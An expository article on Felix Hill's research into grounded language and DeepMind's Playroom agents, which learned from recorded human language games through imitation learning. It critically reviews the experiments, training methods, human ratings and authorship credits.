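# Felix Hill and DeepMind's "Imitating Interactive Intelligence" agents

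## Grounded language and Hill's work on it before the project

In December 2020 a group at DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence laboratory, published "Imitating Interactive Intelligence", a paper about simulated agents that learned to follow instructions and answer questions by imitating recorded interactions between pairs of people. Felix Hill, a co-author, had joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2016, after a doctorate at the University of Cambridge on how neural networks learn from text. At DeepMind he worked mainly on grounded language, in which words are tied to what a learner perceives and does, not only to other words. The long-term hope behind this work, according to the talk abstract on the University of Cambridge's *Grounded language learning in simulated worlds* page, was for machines to learn language by interacting with human users in the real world.

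A situated agent is a program that learns while seeing and acting in an environment, here a simulated 3D one. Its policy, here a neural network, turns what the agent has observed into probabilities for its next action. A reward is a number that the environment returns, higher for better outcomes. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, shifting its policy towards actions that brought more reward. Formally, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ λᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

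### What grounding means

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (June 1990), Stevan Harnad compared a formal symbol system to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads only to more characters. The problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. Harnad proposed tying the names of categories to sensory representations, so that what a system does with the symbol for a horse would depend partly on what horses look like. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he aimed the problem only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rule, and expected neural networks to supply part of the solution. Applying the problem to a neural network that reads only text therefore requires a further argument.

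A network trained only on text learns a word from other words. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by predicting the 15 per cent of words that its training procedure selects. Labelled images add a link between a noun and an appearance, but only in fixed pictures that somebody else chose. Acting in a world adds the learner's own movements and their results, so the learner can link a verb like "put" to a course of action with a visible result.

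Before joining DeepMind, Hill worked on models that learn word meanings from both text and perceptual data. Such models had done better than text-only ones across a range of tests, but researchers had shown this only for concrete nouns. In a 2014 paper, Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen looked for ways to pass perceptual information from concrete nouns to abstract concepts.

### The argument for an agent that acts

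In a 2020 lecture at University College London, with slides titled *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*, Hill used ordinary sentences to argue that understanding language needs background knowledge. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike, and only a reader who knows something about fruit and flies will parse them differently. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, make the same point with a two-sentence story in which John spreads jam on bread and the knife turns out to have had poison on it. Readers infer at once that the bread is now poisonous and that John may die, though the text states neither. On this account, understanding a text means using its words as clues to build a representation of a situation, including the things in it, their relations and what is likely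 to follow.

The next premise is that some of this knowledge does not come from language. On the summary slide, Hill added "not always from language" to the line about background knowledge. McClelland and colleagues support the premise with two findings. The first is that people who have just heard "The man will drink" look at a full wine glass, while after "The man drank" they look at an empty beer glass. The second is that GPT-3, OpenAI's large text-only model of 2020, still did worse than people on questions about everyday physics, although it was trained on far more text than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Neither finding quite proves the premise. The eye movements show that people use sight and language together, but text could still carry the same knowledge in another form, and the GPT-3 result covers only one model from one year.

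Finally, an agent that perceives and acts can acquire the missing knowledge. McClelland and colleagues argue that a learner that connects its actions with their consequences has a basis for notions of cause and effect, agency and object permanence (that things continue to exist when out of sight). It also encounters a world of recombinable parts, since someone who has lifted a cup and a hat has some evidence that lifting is separate from the object lifted. McClelland and colleagues did not propose to ground every word directly. Abstract words would build on concrete ones, as "career" builds on "path", and people would still learn through language about things no one can see, such as ownership.

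This modest argument treats acting as one route to background knowledge, not the only one, and includes no estimate of how much text can supply. Hill's slides similarly give three methods different roles: transformers, the network design behind modern language models, handle meanings that shift with context; self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts missing parts of its own data, supplies background knowledge; and "embodied learning" supplies the knowledge that language does not.

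The lecture closes with a list of further abilities:

- understanding intentions
- social learning
- event cognition, or making sense of experience as a series of events
- fast-mapping, or learning a word from one or two encounters
- goal-directed dialogue

Hill's slides for a Cambridge course, *Situated Language Learning with Policy Gradients*, open with an example of how hard the first of these is, in which someone clears their throat and asks whether the bedroom isn't a bit of a pigsty. None of the words names an action, and it would be difficult to write a program that checks whether the listener did the right thing. Several items on the list also need a second person in the environment, which Hill's experiments up to then had not included.

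### Three experiments

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent from scratch to find and pick up objects. The environment generated the instructions, and a programmed check determined the reward. In the basic word-learning task, the agent faced two objects, read a single word, and received a reward of 1 for selecting the right object or −1 for the wrong one. The vocabulary had 59 words for shapes, colours, surface patterns, and relative size and shade.

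The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It began to learn only when the group added prediction tasks, which give the network something to learn from at every step, not just when it picks an object. The agent had to predict its next view from its current view and action, and the words of the instruction from what was in front of it. It could then handle combinations of colour and shape that the group had held back from training. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less well. Agents that already knew twenty shape words learned twenty new ones faster than agents that knew two, which in turn learned faster than agents starting from scratch. The published curves average the best five of sixteen settings in each condition, so they show better results than the method typically produced.

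In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues asked what in an agent's surroundings helps it handle new combinations of words. As before, the instructions came from templates and the reward from a program. The agent earned the reward when the named object reached the bed or tray, and the episode ended without reward if it put a wrong object there. It learned to lift every object in a set but to put only some of them in place. When told to put one of the others on the bed or tray, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with no further training. The task was easier than it would be in the real world, because lifting an object hardly depended on its shape.

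The group then changed the environment but kept the agent's design the same. When the putting lessons used only three objects and held back seven, agents in the 3D room got 63 per cent of the new commands right, while agents in a flat grid viewed from above got 40 per cent. Centring the grid view on the agent raised the figure to 60 per cent, so most of the 3D room's advantage seems to come from the agent's own point of view and little from the third dimension. On a separate task with colours and shapes, an agent that moved around scored 100 per cent on new combinations, while a network of nearly identical design that judged single still images scored 80 per cent.

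Training on more words also helped agents generalise. On instructions such as "find something that is not a box", agents trained on 6 negated objects succeeded 40 per cent of the time with new ones, which is worse than guessing between the two objects in the room. Agents trained on 100 succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

This evidence only partly supports the premise about acting. Unlike the still-image network, the moving agent chose its own movements, but it also saw many more views of each object. Hill and colleagues liken the benefit to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. A third network that watched the agent's video without steering would have helped to separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing more views. The environment comparisons also rest on five agents per condition.

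In both experiments, a program generated every instruction. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) also used generated instructions for training, with a programmed check of whether the right object was on the right surface, but tested the agent on instructions typed by people. Annotators saw a red object and a white bed or tray, and had to ask somebody to place one on the other without mentioning the colours. Their requests, such as "Keep the cup in atub", contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

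To bridge that gap, the group fed instructions through BERT with its weights frozen, and added typing errors to the training templates by swapping a character for its keyboard neighbour 1 per cent of the time. The resulting agent followed 70 per cent of the human instructions, compared with 56 per cent for the best agent without any weights from text training and 17 per cent for random placement. Without the typing errors, the BERT agents scored between 43 and 54 per cent, so BERT was not enough by itself. Five people who had not played before scored 69 per cent on the same kind of task, though this is a rough estimate from twenty episodes. Unclear instructions also caused them to make mistakes.

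So knowledge from text made a situated agent better at its job, which fits the division of labour in the lecture. But the experiment did not change the source of the reward. An agent of this kind can learn a task only if somebody can write a check for success, which is possible for putting a cup on a tray but not for responding to the remark about the pigsty. The playroom project of December 2020 started from that limit.

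### The objection from text-only models

During the same years, models trained only on text learned to write coherent stories, answer factual questions and solve quantitative reasoning problems. If a model can learn all this by predicting text, the premise that some knowledge comes from outside language may be true but not matter much.

Part of Hill's answer was to build on such a model. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), with Hill as last author, used a language model with 7 billion parameters and left it unaltered. They trained only a vision network, on about three million captioned images, to turn each picture into a short sequence of vectors in the same form as the model's word representations. The combined system could then answer questions about pictures, although it had not been trained to do so. It got 29.5 per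 cent right with no examples and 38.2 per cent after four. A version trained with blacked-out images got 33.3 per cent after four, so much of the score came from patterns learned from text and a smaller part from the pictures. A system with the same design but no prior text training scored zero.

The group also taught the system invented names, such as "dax" and "blicket", by showing it pictures labelled with them. It chose correctly between two new names 58.9 per cent of the time after five pictures of each, compared with 45.3 per cent for a version without access to the pictures. With five names to choose from, it did no better than chance.

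These results partly weaken and partly support Hill's argument. The text model had evidently learned a good deal that transferred to vision, and connecting it to images took a comparatively small addition. But that addition was still necessary, and the system's grasp of new visual words was weak. The experiment also didn't test the value of acting, because the training data were captioned images.

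Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people but could not pick out a coconut. They concluded that text-only models lack meaning because they lack reference, the link from a word to a thing. The following year, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) replied more directly in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejecting this conclusion. "Justice" has meaning but no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and what makes it a stamp is its relation to other concepts, such as paying for it and getting a letter delivered. If meaning lies largely in such relations, text is a plausible place to learn them, because human concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained only on text can recover the key geometry of colour space, with neighbouring colours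 in roughly the right arrangement, which counts against the view that learning about colour requires sight.

They treated reference as one optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts but not others, and added that experience of agency and of a perceptual world like our own may lead to the richest and most human-like understanding in machines. In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, Hill (2024) praised the architecture at length and linked its success to particular theories in linguistics. In the conclusion, however, he wrote that transformer models produce false statements with the same authority as true ones, and that fixing this may require models "grounded to a far greater extent" in a world where a learner can slowly acquire notions of truth and falsehood. He referred readers back to his paper with McClelland for the remaining challenges and possible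 solutions.

Hill kept all three premises in these writings but changed how much weight he gave them. In 2017 Hermann and colleagues had written that an artificial agent's understanding of language "must be grounded and embodied". That still holds for a machine that has to fetch things, since it cannot fetch a cup without finding one. As a general claim about meaning, it conflicts with the 2022 paper, in which a text-only model already has part of the meaning of its words and perception and action "may" enrich it. The 2024 text keeps the "may", and neither text reports an experiment to test the enrichment.

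Whether a model trained on text alone can understand language is still an open question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as split, citing a 2022 survey in which about half of those working on language processing agreed that such a model could, in some non-trivial sense, though models have changed a great deal since then. It lists Piantadosi and Hill's account among three replies to the sceptics. Another holds that a model can inherit reference from the community whose texts it learned from, much as people refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having had contact with it. The third, from Ellie Pavlick, is that the question is empirical and researchers should settle it by examining the models' internal representations. Piantadosi and Hill had similarly argued that only the relations among a model's internal states, not its training data, can reveal what it means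 by a word.

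## The Playroom, its language games and Hill's credited role

The DeepMind group wanted the Playroom to be a setting where one person could ask another for almost anything the surroundings allowed. Such open-ended requests make it hard to program a check for success, because the programmer has to know in advance what people will ask for. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the Playroom and lists 29 contributors, including Josh Abramson, Arun Ahuja and Hill.

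### The room

The Playroom is an L-shaped room, and the Unity game engine generates a new version of it for every episode. The two longest walls measure between 6 and 10 metres, and no part of the room is narrower than 4 metres. Doors, windows and up to eight shelves appear in random places. Two to four pieces of furniture stand against the walls, and between four and twelve small objects lie on the floor or on the furniture. There are 23 kinds of small object, including a rubber duck, a mug, a hairdryer and a toy helicopter, and each object randomly gets one of ten colours and one of three sizes.

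Each feature gives the players something to talk about. The room bends, so a player in one arm cannot see all of the other and may have to walk to find out whether the room contains a train. Colours and sizes vary, so the room can hold both a pink duck and a yellow one, and a speaker who means one of them has to specify its colour, size or place. Storage boxes allow requests to put one thing inside another, tables and beds allow "on top of" and "underneath", and shelves allow "above" and "below". An agent also gains little by memorising where the bed stood, since it will be somewhere else next time.

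Each player controls a simulated robot. People looked around with the mouse, walked with four keys, grabbed and dropped objects, and typed messages into a chat box. The agents had much the same controls. They saw the room as an image of 96 by 72 pixels and chose 15 actions a second. Since each player sees only from their own position, one often knows something that the other doesn't. Because both players have bodies in the room, one can also ask the other to bring something over or to stand behind the speaker.

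### One language game, step by step

The group organised its recordings as language games, short episodes for two players. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. A game runs as follows:

1. The software generates a room and shows the setter a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something". The solver does not see it.
2. In some games the setter also gets a modifier, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour".
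3. The setter walks around to find out what the room contains.
4. The setter makes up an instruction that fits both the prompt and the room, and types it into the chat. Setters took 26 seconds on average to get this far.
5. The solver moves, handles objects or types an answer, which took 28 seconds on average.
6. The setter presses a key to end the game, either satisfied with the result or certain that the solver cannot succeed. Otherwise the game stops after two minutes.

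The players were contractors whom DeepMind recruited through Google's internal labelling service and paid by the hour. They sat in two groups, far enough apart that partners could not see each other's screens or talk outside the game. They swapped roles every half hour and changed partners every hour, so everyone spent equal time as setter and solver.

In one recorded game, the setter had the lifting prompt, looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. The setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, but the keyboard also fit the instruction, and the group counted the game as a success. In Hill's earlier experiments, a program chose the target object beforehand. With the aeroplane as the target, that method would have scored lifting the keyboard as a mistake.

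The example also points to a weakness in such data. The solver's side of the recording contains the instruction and what the solver did, but not what the setter meant, so an agent that learns from it cannot tell that the solver did something the setter hadn't intended.

### Between free play and fixed scripts

The group collected a small part of the data by letting people do as they liked in the Playroom. For the rest, it wanted particular words, skills and kinds of interaction to appear in chosen proportions. The game counts reflect that choice, with 49,263 games for the plain lifting prompt and 14,354 for the prompt to put objects in a row.

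A fuller case for prompts came a year later, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the paper on the project's next agent. The group gave three reasons against relying on free play:

- Adults arrive with complicated intentions and take simple abilities for granted, so they may seldom show an agent something as basic as identifying an object.
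- Left to themselves, players may settle into a few favourite activities.
- Unsupervised play may fill the data with unwanted biases.

Fixed scripts have the opposite fault, because the researchers would have to think of every script in advance, and the group considered it impossible to cover the ambiguity and nuance of ordinary requests this way. The group called prompts "a middle ground". The researchers choose the type of request, while the setter chooses the object, the wording and the level of difficulty. For example, a setter prompted to ask about the existence of an object could ask whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture.

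These are design arguments, not experimental findings, but the argument against scripts is hard to dispute after the magenta table. The argument against free play is weaker because it depends on what the agent is for. Data from prompts show how people word a request chosen for them, but reveal much less about what they would ask for unprompted. The group partly conceded this in 2020, when it described the games as "somewhat stereotyped scenarios". One prompt let the setter choose the activity, but it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the games.

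The name "language game" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one, and used the term for speech together with the activity it belongs to. The setter and solver closely resemble that pair. The paper credits him in a single footnote, which refers to his ideas about the usefulness of communication, but it doesn't develop a theory of meaning from them. Wittgenstein's own examples were much broader and included telling jokes, thanking and praying. The group sorted possible interactions into four types (questions and answers, instructions, play, and dialogue) and in 2020 worked only on the first two.

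### What the group recorded

The 2020 dataset contains 610,608 games. The group trained on 549,468 of them and held out 61,140 for validation. The group reported 24 base prompts and up to 10 modifiers, but the appendix gives the wording of only 17 prompts, plus a game count without the wording for one more.

The group estimated that this came to about two years of interaction, which it compared with the time a child needs to become fluent in speech, while admitting the comparison was crude. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) wrote of "more than a year" in DeepMind's blog post on the project. The two figures are compatible, because the games averaged 55 seconds each and add up to about 1.06 years on the clock, or twice that if both players' time is counted.

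Setters produced 320,144 different utterances, roughly one for every two games, with an average length of 7.5 words. The group treated each as a separate task. This overcounts tasks when two wordings ask for the same thing, and undercounts them when the same sentence requires quite different behaviour in a different room. The number is best read as a measure of how much people varied their phrasing. Solvers typed less, with 26,023 different utterances averaging about four words.

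The agents had a vocabulary of about 550 words, although human players could type whatever they liked. Software first corrected the players' spelling mistakes, partly from a hand-made table of common ones. The group then took the 500 most frequent words from a sample of the data, added the words it needed for its scripted tests, and replaced everything else with a single marker for an unknown word. The resulting language was still far larger than the template language of Hill's earlier putting task.

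### Hill in the contribution lists

The 2020 paper ends with a list of what each of its 29 contributors worked on. Hill's entry is "data and tasks, environment development, writing", followed by "sub-effort lead for environment development". Nathaniel Wong had the same title, so the two shared the lead on building the Playroom. Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap led the overall effort, and Abramson was technical lead. Hill's entry does not include agent development, imitation learning, the models that predicted human ratings, or running experiments.

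His listed role then shrank. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (December 2021) credits Hill only with environment development. It credits Wong the same way and lists no environment lead, so the change does not necessarily mean that somebody had replaced Hill. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (May 2022) does not name Hill as an author or in its acknowledgements, though it cites the 2017 paper on which he was second author. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2022) does not list him as an author either, but its acknowledgements name him first, without giving a reason. Wong remained an author throughout, credited each time with environment development.

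These lists are good evidence of which parts of the project Hill worked on, but not of who had which idea. In 2020, nine people were credited with environment development and twelve with data and tasks, the category that best fits the language games. The list doesn't show who proposed the prompts, who thought of Wittgenstein, how the work was divided between Hill and Wong, or which passages each person credited with writing wrote. The names are in alphabetical order, so Hill's position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. DeepMind also didn't apply one standard of authorship everywhere, since its blog post names only 24 of the 29 authors.

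### Links with Hill's earlier work

Hill had written the instruction-following paper with Wong, Soňa Mokrá and Tim Harley, and all four worked on the Playroom, Mokrá on agents and experiments and Harley on data, tasks and engineering. Stephen Clark and Adam Santoro, who had worked with Hill on his study of what helps an agent generalise, also took part, and Santoro helped lead agent development. Jay McClelland, who had co-written that study too, was not an author in 2020, but the group thanked him for "formative initial discussions".

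The group said its research programme was in keeping with the call by McClelland, Hill and their co-authors to study language as part of a situation, and that its aims were close in spirit to those of the 2017 paper by Hermann, Hill and colleagues. It also cited the generalisation study when it called the grounding of language in an agent's senses and movements "fundamentally interesting".

The room in which Hill and colleagues studied generalisation also ran in Unity and showed the world from the agent's viewpoint. It drew a white box around any object within reach, much as the Playroom outlines objects that a player can grab.

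The instruction-following study resembles the Playroom more closely in how it collected language. For one test, Hill and colleagues put each of 40 annotators in a simulated room with a single object and had them write down what they found. They preferred this to collecting paraphrases of template sentences because it was closer to the position of somebody instructing a robot. In the other test, annotators were told not to mention colours, an instruction very similar to a prompt with a modifier. The resemblance makes it plausible that the language games grew partly out of this work, but no document confirms it, and several other people on the project had experience with human data. At the end of the same paper, Hill and colleagues proposed extending the approach to more verbs, to questions and to dialogue. The Playroom included the first two within the year.

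The group wrote in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* that language in earlier research had typically described behaviour lasting only a few seconds, whereas an interaction in the Playroom could take more than a minute. It also wrote that earlier studies had kept to fairly constrained behaviour in uncluttered rooms with few objects, and cited Hill's own generalisation study. That description fits the study's putting task, which used three movable objects, a bed and a tray.

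The largest change was the source of the instructions. In the instruction-following study, Hill and colleagues had used people's own words only for testing. Playroom agents trained on such words from the start, along with recordings of what other people had done in response. The new agents also had to produce language. Hill's earlier agents had chosen among 26 actions, all for moving or handling objects, whereas a Playroom agent could answer questions and, in the setter's role, ask them. The group found producing language difficult because a typical game contained only one or two utterances among well over a thousand time steps.

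## Learning by imitation, and how people rated the result

Even with the recordings, the group had no program that could check whether a solver had done what the setter wanted. People could judge this, and an agent could be trained on their ratings of its attempts. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that the agent should learn to imitate people first, because rating an untrained agent would waste nearly all of the raters' time.

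### Why imitation came first

Suppose a rater marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The mark cannot carry more information about the agent's behaviour than its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which measures in bits how uncertain the outcome was beforehand. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rating carries at most 0.011 bits, because the rater almost always writes "failure". At 57 per cent, the rate the group's best agent later reached, the ceiling is 0.99 bits, about 86 times as much. The weaker agent would also need around a thousand attempts, on average, before the rater saw it succeed even once.

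Raters could instead compare two bad attempts and pick the better one. The group accepted that this might give an untrained agent some direction, but expected a long early period of little improvement, with people supplying judgements throughout.

A result from reinforcement-learning theory, the performance difference lemma, suggests a way out. It writes the gap between an expert and an agent as

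Σₛ p\*(s) Σₐ [π\*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a),

where p\*(s) is how often the expert is in situation s, π\* and π are the policies of the expert and the agent, and Q(s, a) is how well the agent does if it takes action a there and then carries on in its own way. An agent that starts out acting at random seldom gets into the situations where an expert spends its time, so it gets little feedback about them. But if it chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert, the bracket is zero and the gap disappears, whatever Q happens to be. Nobody has to define a good outcome first. The group therefore set out to build a behavioural prior, a policy that already acts roughly as people do, and called this the paper's principal achievement.

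The same calculation has since come up in arguments about language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a succeed-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. It also warns that these figures are upper limits, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reward is so effective in practice because its few bits all concern the task. It still holds that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reward can teach it much, and that this has to come from earlier training on examples. So the group's argument holds up as a reason to start with imitation and use reward later. It doesn't show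 that imitation works better than reward once an agent is competent, and the group didn't claim that it does.

### The training, step by step

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action a human took in the same recorded situation. For each game, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ),

where aₜ is the human's action at step t and o₀ to oₜ are the observations up to then. If the policy gave the human's action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave 0.01, the step adds 4.6. The agent learned from both players' sides of the recordings. Because players spend much of a game doing nothing, the group cut each idle stretch down to two steps. The agent doesn't act at all during this training, which spares it trial and error but also means that it never sees the results of its own mistakes.

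Those mistakes can compound, because each one takes the agent into situations that people did not reach in the recordings, where it has had no practice and is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the shortfall grows with εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. If each error affected only its own step, the shortfall would grow with εT. A solver's average turn lasts 28 seconds, or about 420 decisions. At one error per thousand decisions, an agent loses an average of about 0.4 steps per turn if errors stay isolated, but about 77 if the first error ruins every step after it.

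Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that with a logarithmic loss, the kind the group used, the penalty can be linear rather than quadratic if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The quadratic penalty can remain when the expert's actions vary, as those of people in the Playroom surely did. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) also derives a quadratic upper bound for cloning when the learner rounds continuous actions to a fixed set, as the Playroom agents did with mouse movements.

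A more immediate problem for cloning was that the recordings contained little speech. The group added two auxiliary tasks that let the network learn from many more steps, much as prediction tasks had done in Hill's 2017 experiment. In language matching, the network received an image from a solver's recording and an instruction, and had to decide whether the instruction came from that game or another one. "Lift a red robot" usually went with a red object near the centre of the view, so linking words to appearances helped. In the other task, the network had to decide whether a given object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The simulator supplied the answers, so this task used more than recorded human behaviour, but the agent had no such help during tests.

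The auxiliary tasks had a large effect on the agents' speech. When an agent trained by cloning alone played the setter and named a coloured object, the room contained that object 24 per cent of the time. With them, the figure rose to 66 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for people.

To let the agent learn from its own behaviour, the group used a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, receives the instruction and about one second of what a solver sees, and estimates the probability D that the clip comes from a human recording. The agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D), which is 2.3 when D is 0.9 and only 0.1 when D is 0.1. Both networks keep training, so the reward changes as the agent improves. Unlike cloning, this can teach an agent to recover when it strays from the kinds of situations people get into. It worked only over short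 periods, because the group discounted later rewards so steeply that a reward one second away counted for about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

A discriminator can also separate people from agents by accidental details, such as the exact shade of a few pixels. To discourage this, the group randomly cropped, rotated and sheared the images, and trained the discriminator on language matching too. In one example, a solver put a white robot on the bed as instructed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the group changed "white" to "red" in the instruction and ran the discriminator on the same episode, it gave little reward. Even so, the discriminator rewards resemblance to people and has no separate measure of success.

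The solver also needed instructions while it practised. The group trained one agent for both roles, and it acted as the setter whenever it received a prompt. In the practice games, two copies of the agent shared a Playroom. The setter looked around and typed an instruction, and the solver tried to carry it out and received the discriminator's reward. The setter received no reward in these games, so the agent learned from the recordings how to set tasks. Early in training, its instructions were often impossible to carry out, so in half of the practice games the group rebuilt a room from a recording and replayed the human setter's actions in it, a technique it called setter replay.

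### What each part added on a simple task

The group compared the ingredients on the task of putting a named object on the bed, which was much like the one in Hill's 2019 generalisation study. The agents trained on 40,498 successful human episodes with computer-generated instructions. A program scored the agents by checking which object ended up on the bed, but its scores were not used in training.

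GAIL with the auxiliary tasks but no cloning never improved on its random starting point. This fits the argument about ratings, since a discriminator can easily distinguish a flailing agent from a person, so the agent gets little reward. Cloning alone produced an agent that put things on the bed but seemed to choose them at random, so it had learned the movements but not what the nouns meant. Adding GAIL to cloning gave reasonable results, adding the auxiliary tasks instead did about as well or better, and all three together did best. The group did not run every combination, and the task could not test setter replay because it had no setter role.

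### How people rated the agents

The group used human raters to evaluate agents on the full range of language games. It replayed human setters from games kept out of training, let an agent respond as the solver, and asked raters to watch each episode and mark it as successful or not. Raters scored around 10,000 episodes for each agent. They counted only a solver's first answer to a question, and the group left out two prompts that need the setter to react, such as asking for an object to be handed over. In a separate test, the same agent played both roles, and an episode counted as a success only if raters approved of both sides.

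| Training | Success as solver | Success in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% | 10% |
| Cloning and auxiliary tasks | 37% | 24% |
| The above with interactive training (GAIL) | 47% | 34% |
| The above with setter replay | 57% | 40% |
| People | above 90% | – |

Cloned agents without vision or without language succeeded as solvers less than 5 per cent of the time, so guessing isn't enough to do the task. The auxiliary tasks, which concern only what the network learns to recognise, brought the largest single gain, 17 points. The practice games with and without setter replay together added another 20 points.

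At a success rate of 20 per cent, a rating can already carry up to 0.72 bits, so by the group's own argument for imitating first, plain cloning would have been enough to make human feedback worth collecting. The further methods were worthwhile because they produced a better agent.

The recorded test may have favoured the best agent, which had practised with replayed human setters, but the agents finished in the same order in live games. In 27,895 live episodes with four agents, people played the setter in real time, and raters judged the recordings afterwards. The best agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time (60 per cent on instructions and 57 per cent on questions). The group suggested that live setters may have helped slightly by keeping out of the solver's way.

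Several people rated some of the episodes, which shows how reliable the ratings are. For games between people, individual ratings matched the majority verdict 88 per cent of the time for one role and 92 per cent for the other (the paper's main text and appendix differ on which is which). For the best agent, they matched 88 per cent of the time in both roles. These figures are slightly inflated because each rating is also part of the majority it is compared with. Disagreement on this scale could obscure a gap of two or three points, but hardly the gaps of about ten points or more between the agents. Training is a larger source of uncertainty, because the group trained each type of agent only twice and picked the run that scored better on scripted probe tasks, which have a fixed instruction and a programmed check of success.

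On held-out recordings, the two agents with interactive training, which people preferred, gave lower probabilities to what the human solver had actually done than the agents without it. The cloning loss adds up errors over every step, but most steps hardly matter. For example, somebody who turns left around a table instead of right has made a different choice but still fetches the duck. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) later described this as a general weakness of imitation, which treats each moment of an interaction as equally important. The group therefore could not choose its best agent by looking at the loss it was training on.

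### The orange duck

Hill's earlier experiments had tested whether an agent that knows two words can follow a new combination of them. The group repeated the test with an agent trained on human language. It removed about 23,000 recorded games that contained an orange duck, whether or not anybody had mentioned the duck, and kept orange ducks out of the practice rooms. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours stayed. The group then told the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also held ducks of other colours, and asked it the colour of the duck in rooms where the only duck was orange. The agent did almost as well as one trained on the same number of games with orange ducks left in.

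In 2019, Hill and colleagues found that agents in a 3D room picked the right object 97 per cent of the time for colour and shape pairs withheld from training. "Imitating Interactive Intelligence" extends that result to people's own wording and more cluttered rooms.

The duck test was easier in one way, though. Hill and colleagues had withheld every pairing between one set of colours and one set of shapes, whereas the Playroom group withheld only one of the 230 pairings that its small objects and colours allow, and the colour and the object were each thoroughly familiar. The result therefore doesn't show how the agent would handle unfamiliar objects, new verbs, or words such as "not", which Hill's agents had handled far worse than colours. The group picked the orange duck at random and expected other pairs to behave the same way, which is plausible, but it tested only one. The agent had also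 practised deciding whether a named colour and object were in view, with the network averaging the two word representations to stand for the pair. This trained it directly to combine colours with nouns, and the group did not repeat the test without this training, so the result can't be attributed to imitation alone.

Another experiment tested whether skills carried over between kinds of request. The group took out about 73,000 games whose instructions contained "put", "place" or "position", then returned an eighth of them. An agent trained on that eighth alone reached 7 per cent of the score achieved with all the data. Adding the other kinds of games raised this to 60 per cent. An agent can evidently learn much of what it takes to put a mug near a chair, such as finding the mug and picking it up, from games with other kinds of instructions.

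### Objections and replies

An agent that copies people will copy their mistakes. The group acknowledged this, listing misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention among the things its agents were learning. Its answer was to correct the agents later with human feedback. Copied mistakes matter more for how good such an agent can eventually become than for the 2020 results. Raters passed 93 per cent of the human instruction-following games, so a perfect copy of the players would fail about 7 per cent of the time, while the best agent failed more than 40 per cent of the time.

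That gap is a more serious objection. The group replied that failed attempts often came close to what the setter had asked for, and that more data should help. Between 34,000 and 548,000 games, each doubling of the data raised scores on the scripted probe tasks by about the same amount. This is encouraging, but each further gain of that size takes twice as many hours of paid play as the one before. Progress was also uneven across tasks. On the counting task, the best agent was right 28 per cent of the time, the same score as the cloned agent that could not see, while people scored 85 per cent. In the blog post for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the group acknowledged "many tasks that they [the agents] cannot cope with".

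Later agents came much closer to matching people. By 2022, DeepMind had reported an agent that reached 92 per cent of human performance in live tests after training with human feedback. This was a new agent in the larger Playhouse, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that a later DeepMind agent, which plays video games, approaches the performance of first-time human players when it first tries an unfamiliar game.

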